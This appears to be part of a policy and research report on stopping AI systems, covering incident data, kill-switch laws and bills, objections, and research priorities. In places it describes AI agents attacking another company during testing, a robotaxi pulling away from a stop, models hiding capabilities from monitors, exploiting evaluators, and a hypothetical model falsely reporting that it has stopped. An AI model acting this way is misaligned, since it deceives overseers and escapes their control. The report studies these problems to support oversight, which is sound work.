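Perez's figures also imply that in 47 of the 120 incidents with agents, somebody could have stopped the agent but nobody did. Another 38 incidents ended in a stop, and in 35 the authority or technology to stop the agent was missing. New powers or better switches might not have helped in those 47 cases, which resemble the escalator accident.

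People stopped the system in 32% of incidents involving agents, compared with 18% of other incidents. Perez cannot tell whether this is because people are warier of agents or because agents are more dangerous. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted a stop. One was a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022. The data end in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

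The classifications are uncertain. The two models' classifications of what had stopped the system matched in 80% of incidents, but their classifications of whether a stop had been possible matched in only 60%. Perez then decided the cases where they differed. He also reviewed 24 difficult cases where they had matched and changed the classification in five.

### What existing laws require

In a second study, Perez examined 40 laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible. The study does not cover every country, and some of the laws it includes have not yet taken effect.

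| Law | Who can or must act | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A company using a high-risk system must suspend its use; authorities can have a system withdrawn from the market | The company has reason to think the system presents a risk; an authority finds a risk or a breach |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Developers and service providers must shut down at a government agency's request | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
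| Korea, Framework Act on AI | A minister can order a company to end a violation | An investigation finds a breach |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system; agencies can require suspension | A serious incident |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers must stop producing and spreading the content; regulators can suspend the service | Illegal content; for suspension, a serious case or refusal to correct it |
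| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers must limit or stop the service; regulators can order it to stop | A major security threat; for an order, a serious breach or refusal to correct it |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A developer must revoke a customer's licence | The customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content |

Only the EU law, the first of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law apply to an AI system in operation. The others apply to a service or to one customer's right to use a system.

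Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Their developers must enable the person overseeing the system to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, and no public authority may press the button. A regulator that finds a system dangerous can require its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The European Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it.

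Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behavior, including through data poisoning and manipulated inputs. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as one possible way to make a system robust. Neither Article 15 nor Article 14, which covers human oversight, expressly requires the stop button to keep working during an attack. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

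In Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown, and the developer or provider must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the means to carry out a shutdown, so an agency could send a binding request to a company that has no way to comply. Korea's newer AI law does not require companies to build a shutdown mechanism either, though it allows for funding research into how one could work.

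The Chinese rules deal mainly with content and consumer services. Under the 2026 measures, a provider that limits or stops a service because of a major security threat must keep the relevant records, which is more than most other laws require. Separate, non-binding Chinese guidelines from May 2026 call on service providers to set up emergency intervention mechanisms.

Under many of these laws, the regulated company decides whether the conditions for a stop are met. A European hospital must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to suspect a risk, but it monitors the system according to the developer's instructions and cannot inspect the model. Perez proposes requiring the regulator to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period when such users provide credible evidence.

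A California law, and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report certain serious incidents to a public office, but neither authorises that office to stop the model involved. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to undermine the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily committed to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

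According to Perez, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover delaying a model's development or release, but not halting a model that is already running.

### Proposals in the United States

The United States had no federal law on stopping AI systems as of early October 2026. A June executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to get early access to new models, but did not authorise compulsory licensing. An accord that six companies signed at the White House in September recommends controls and audits but does not mention halting a system.

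In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under their control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would carry one out, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

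The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress in July, would let the federal government order a stop. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

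The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
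- The system escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then check. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, so a company with the minimum revenue could lose a year's income from the system in 25 days.

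The bill's conditions for an order are too narrow in some respects. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill's text requires an incident to have occurred first. The bypass that led to the Fable 5 order would probably not have qualified, because none of the four conditions covers a user getting past a model's safeguards without a serious result.

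The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office, Lieu cited AI agents' hacking of other companies as a reason to pass the bill that year. But OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so a company in that position could argue that the bill did not apply. The government could answer that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment.

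The fourth condition, by contrast, is very broad. An agent that misunderstands an instruction and deletes the wrong emails might count as pursuing an unintended goal. The proportionality requirement would limit what the secretary could order in response, but not whether the power applies.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced models, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. As A News reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the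 same name on 24 September.

Another House bill, the Frontier Act, covers AI development instead of systems in use. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's work on AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). None of these bills had become law by early October. Semafor reported that only a different bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting, had a chance of passing before 2027.

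### Objections to mandated kill switches

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that if a government shut down a widely used model, many organisations that depend on it could have their work disrupted overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Both recommend preparing fallback plans, and Barlet advises against relying on a single provider. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of service without the AI.

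More precise controls would also reduce the disruption. The Fable 5 order was aimed at foreign nationals, but everyone lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend individual accounts or patterns of use. Under the act, the secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving dependent work to an earlier version. Such controls help only if the company can identify the right users. A company that does not know its users' nationality still could not limit an order like the one in June to foreign nationals.

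The Kill Switch Act's thresholds partly address Paul's worry about medical software, although he was objecting to Kennedy's bill. Most makers of prescription software would be far too small for the Act to cover. But an order against a large company could still stop their software from working if it relied on that company's model.

A government could also abuse the power, for example to punish a company it dislikes. Kennedy's bill avoids this by leaving the switch with the companies, but they lose revenue when they stop a popular model, so they may wait too long. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, for which the bill sets no deadline. An order has no expiry date, and the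 bill does not say when the system may restart.

Perez's proposal has stronger safeguards. Each order would state its reasons, specify the activity to be stopped and expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. It would also set the conditions for restarting and name who may certify that the company has met them. Without a dedicated stopping power, the government could still act. In the Fable 5 case, it used an export control that had none of these safeguards.

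The hardest objection to answer is that a kill switch does not reach copies elsewhere. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point notes that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and somebody would have to find all of it to shut it down. SB 1047 accepted this limit by covering only the derivatives a developer controlled. Guccione replies that a kill switch would not address every risk but would at least set an emergency baseline for the leading developers. That is a reasonable case for requiring one where the most capable models run only on their developers' servers, but it weakens as downloadable models become comparably capable.

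Regulators have ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures without proper consent. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, but outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has kept a copy.

Perez would therefore let an authority send emergency orders to the companies that provide computing power, host models or connect agents to their tools. No law in his survey gives an authority this power. Such an order could stop a stolen copy of a model running on a rented server, if the authority knew which server to name and could enforce the order in the country where the server was.

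## Whether the two goals deserve priority now

Regulators can only require stop mechanisms and defences that engineers know how to build. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues gave this as a reason for safety research, arguing that once researchers have solutions ready, regulators can set stricter, more practical and less intrusive standards. But researchers who work on interrupting and defending today's systems have less time for other safety problems, and they disagree about which problems should come first.

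### The case for starting now

Supporters point out that people can measure progress on both goals. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives three reasons to test a model by attacking it. Somebody may attack it in earnest, searching for its worst mistake shows how badly it can fail, and the results measure progress towards human ability that ordinary accuracy doesn't capture. Only the first reason requires a real attacker, so a car maker might run such tests even if nobody wants to sabotage its cars.

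Both goals also concern systems people already use, such as agents that handle email and payments. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that waiting makes safety harder to add. They cite a report written for the US Department of Defense that found that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions are made early in a system's development. Engineers designed the internet as an academic tool without security in mind, and decades of patches have not fully secured it.

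Solutions also need time, because experts can overlook a flaw for years. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which passed peer review and stood for years before somebody found the error. Many defences against prompt injection likewise looked nearly perfect, though for a shorter time, until Nasr and colleagues attacked them.

People who disagree about long-term risk can still support this work. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their 2021 paper for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of human extinction. Hendrycks later recommended many of the same research areas in an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, as ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

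### Evaluators that a model can learn to fool

The last argument for giving them priority is that later safety methods depend on robustness. Developers often train one model using a second model that scores its answers in place of a human judge. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 FAR.AI essay, argues that such training rewards the first model for exploiting the second model's mistakes.

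Suppose an evaluator judges 999 answers in 1,000 correctly but gives the remaining one a higher score than any good answer. Somebody who checks a single random answer will almost never see the mistake. If the developer has the model write 3,000 answers and rewards the one with the highest score, the chance of rewarding a mistake is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Training then makes the model more likely to produce such answers. A simple search for higher scores is enough to cause this, without any awareness that people are being fooled.

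The FAR.AI essay gives several examples. Evaluators of language models have given high scores to gibberish, so developers add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. A system trained on human judgements learned to look as if it were grasping an object without doing so. Networks trained to resist altered images sometimes learned only to defeat the usual attack methods, and still failed on images an attacker had prepared against a different network.

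Greater skill may not protect an evaluator. FAR.AI trained an opponent from scratch to attack the Go program KataGo. The opponent won decisively after 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received, or after 6% as much when KataGo had added protection. KataGo plays far better than any human when it searches about 2,000 positions before each move, but a later opponent still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million.

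The risk depends on how developers use the evaluator. The essay rates it as high when the evaluator's scores directly train the model, and as low to medium when the model learns by imitating examples. A test that developers run only after training gives the model no direct reward for passing. But if they adjust the training and try again each time the model fails, they may end up selecting a model that fools the test.

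The same problem could affect training for interruptibility. If an evaluator rewards a model for stopping on request but checks only whether the model reports that it has stopped, the model may learn to report this while a job it started keeps running. A developer could find out how serious the problem is by comparing the evaluator's scores with an independent check of what was still running. If the scores kept rising while the independent results got worse, the model would be learning to exploit the evaluator.

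This argument is stronger for making evaluators robust than for protecting products. It did not lead FAR.AI to recommend robustness research in general, which the essay describes as a crowded field with modest progress. FAR.AI prefers methods that still work when an evaluator is fooled. Developers could use several different kinds of evaluators, or keep the final tests separate from training. They could also periodically reset the model to an earlier version and retrain it with the current evaluator. The evaluator would then only have to avoid being fooled by the same trick twice, and a large difference between the two trained models would suggest that the first had exploited the evaluator.

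### Whether progress will last

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that another decade of research on attacks and defences may produce little. Researchers have not solved even the problem of small changes to images, where the rules are simple and the best classifiers still get about a quarter of the attacked images wrong. Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made the problem harder in three ways:

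- *Defining it.* Success used to mean a wrong label. Now a tester has to decide whether a piece of text is harmful.
- *Solving it.* A program can calculate which changes to an image increase the error most. Text offers no such smooth path.
- *Evaluating it.* Researchers often use another language model as the judge. A defence that filters text in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still miss whatever the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

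This weakens the claim that robustness is easy to measure. Tests of agents avoid part of the difficulty, because a tester can name one forbidden action, such as forwarding a certain file, and check the log. But Rando and colleagues include prompt injection among the problems that are hard to define, and a real attacker can choose an action that no tester thought of.

The FAR.AI essay gave a more hopeful example in 2023, the history of cryptography, where defenders failed for decades before they succeeded. DES, an encryption standard from 1975, had been broken by 1999, while its successor from 2001 has withstood intense study. However, cryptographers could state exactly what an attacker must not be able to do, and Rando and colleagues object that nobody can yet do this for language models. A defence would be good evidence against their pessimism if it survived several years of adaptive attacks,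 rather than only showing a low attack rate in the year of its release.

Methods that work on weak systems may also fail on stronger ones. The FAR.AI essay concedes that most robustness research uses image classifiers, which are a poor guide to highly capable systems, and Yudkowsky raised a similar doubt about the early results on interruption. Hendrycks notes that a model aware of its situation could get around techniques for detecting dishonesty. Such a model might also obey every stop order it recognised as a test.

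Some methods of stopping a model, such as revoking a login, do not depend on what the model understands. For methods that do, researchers could repeat the same stop tests on each new generation of models, making some tests obvious and hiding others in ordinary work. If the difference between results on the obvious and hidden tests grew as models became more capable, earlier results would be poor evidence that later models are safe. The FAR.AI essay proposes a similar comparison to show whether robustness improves more slowly than general ability as models grow.

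In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. These estimates are subjective, and "solved" means only that attackers cannot practically cause a catastrophe. A funder could respond by spending more on robustness, which may otherwise remain unsolved, or by spending the money on limiting the damage instead, as FAR.AI prefers.

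### Stops that come too late

One criticism of interruption, which Hendrycks lists without necessarily agreeing, is that detecting a rogue model does not help anyone stop it if it is already almost unstoppable. The wholesaler's payment agent had a milder form of this problem, since nearly all the losses came before anyone used the stop.

Hendrycks answers that good detectors should catch dangerous systems while they are still doing harm on a small scale. Detection is therefore part of the work on interruption, but it has received less attention than robustness. When he wrote, the most cited paper on anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs or behaviour, had little more than 1,000 citations, while one paper on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000. Citations do not measure money or staff, but the gap suggests that researchers had studied attacks much more than detection.

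Realistic drills could show whether stopping is worth the effort for a given system. The organisation would compare the total delay before the agent halts with the time between the first visible sign of trouble and irreversible damage. If the damage comes first, the organisation needs earlier warnings, slower actions or approval in advance.

A visible stop button could make matters worse if people trusted it too much. Tsipursky's proposed drills guard against this by independently checking that everything has stopped. The FAR.AI essay raises a related concern about defences, that people will come to treat "adversarial robustness" and "safety" as the same thing.

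In the wholesaler's case, blocking the bank login instantly saved one minute, so the faster block would do more harm than good if overconfidence in it made staff two minutes slower to react. To test for this effect, an experimenter could give two groups the same agent and show only one of them a stop button. If that group granted the agent more permissions or checked it less often, the harm from false confidence would have to be weighed against the time the button saved.

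### Whether companies would do the work anyway

Companies lose customers when attackers misuse their products, so they have a commercial incentive to improve robustness without help from safety researchers. The FAR.AI essay predicts that this incentive will become much stronger. If a large part of the world economy comes to depend on vulnerable AI, spending on robustness could match today's total spending on information security.

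*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) argues that the attacks in research papers seldom work on real systems, and questions whether researchers should give robustness more attention if those systems are hardly exposed. This was a fair criticism of much research on altered images, but it applies less well to agents whose tasks include reading strangers' emails and web pages.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not think commercial incentives are enough. They cite Boeing, which accepted unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Strict rules usually follow such disasters, too late for the first victims. The FAR.AI essay's forecast has the same weakness, because most of the money would arrive after people already depended on vulnerable systems.

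Companies might also get more robust models simply by making them more capable. The FAR.AI essay describes this as one of the easiest routes and therefore recommends judging research by whether it narrows the gap between a model's average and worst performance. Hendrycks thinks general progress barely helps. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, more capable models were only slightly more robust, which fits his view better.

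The commercial argument is weaker for interruptibility. Hendrycks recommends research on "power-averseness", which means training models not to gain more power than a task needs, partly because such models would be easier to shut down. He notes that this could make them less valuable, especially to militaries. Even for robustness, a company may fix a flaw that loses customers' money long before one that affects only the evaluators it uses in training. Records of which flaws companies fixed without outside pressure, and how quickly, would show where independent research adds the most.

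### Systems that rarely need stopping

Some critics would rather prevent dangerous behaviour than prepare to interrupt it. Hendrycks lists a related criticism of anomaly detection, which is that engineers working with other dangerous technologies prefer preventing a hazard to protecting people from it. Thorstad's argument supports a similar view, since an agent that gives weight to human wishes may not need special training to accept being stopped. Such training can also reduce performance, as it did for the agents that were neutral about the length of their runs.

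But an agent that does a great deal of work still needs a way to be stopped, even if its failure rate is low. If it needs stopping in one task out of 100,000 and completes 10,000 tasks a day, somebody will need to stop it about every ten days. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, a tester would need about 300,000 independent tasks without a failure. The tester would probably need an automated evaluator to check that many, which brings back the problem of evaluators that a model can fool.

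When deciding how much to rely on prevention, a developer should consider both how often an agent fails and how much harm each failure does. An expensive stop mechanism is justified for an agent that could empty a bank account, even if it has never tried to, but may not be for one that occasionally misfiles a document.

### How research agendas rank the two goals

The 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues divides safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety, which covers risks in how people handle AI systems. Unlike robustness, interruption has no area of its own. The closest match is in monitoring, where the paper calls for detectors that warn operators and trigger a fail-safe.

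Hendrycks's later essay rates research areas from one to three on importance, neglect (how few people work on them) and tractability (how easily researchers can make progress).

| Area | Importance | Neglect | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Power-averseness | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Finding hidden backdoors | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The ratings differ only in how neglected each area is. By these ratings, one more researcher would do more good working on power-averseness, where Hendrycks counted only a handful of people, than on robustness. He does see neglected problems within robustness, such as unanticipated kinds of attack and large models that academics cannot afford to study.

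Broader agendas tend to list priorities without ranking them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes both goals among its ten principles for managing agents but does not rank the principles. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) note that neither the Consensus's 2025 edition nor that year's *International AI Safety Report* explicitly ranks research directions. They set out to produce such a ranking with their survey.

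O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one of 105 research areas for importance and tractability, each on a scale from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in economic harm. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring clear progress. They multiplied the two average ratings to give each area a score out of 25.

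Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents came fourth, with 19.70. The rest of the top five concerned forecasting or testing what models can do, and none was about defending models against attack. The order is fragile, though, because only three people rated the importance of the top area, which scored 21.25. All three gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, it would have scored 19.83 and come third. Oversight and monitoring had nine ratings on each scale.

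The experts rated eight other areas as highly important but too large for $10 million. Several concern ordinary security that a stop mechanism also needs, such as controlling access and protecting the keys to model weights. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for this kind of work.

*Introducing AI Security Priorities*, an agenda from the AI security company Irregular, finds a similar divide. Its most cost-effective priorities are shared resources, common assessment methods and practices for responding to incidents. The most important ones tend to require either deep technical research or cooperation between AI companies, security organisations and governments, and many are among the hardest to carry out.
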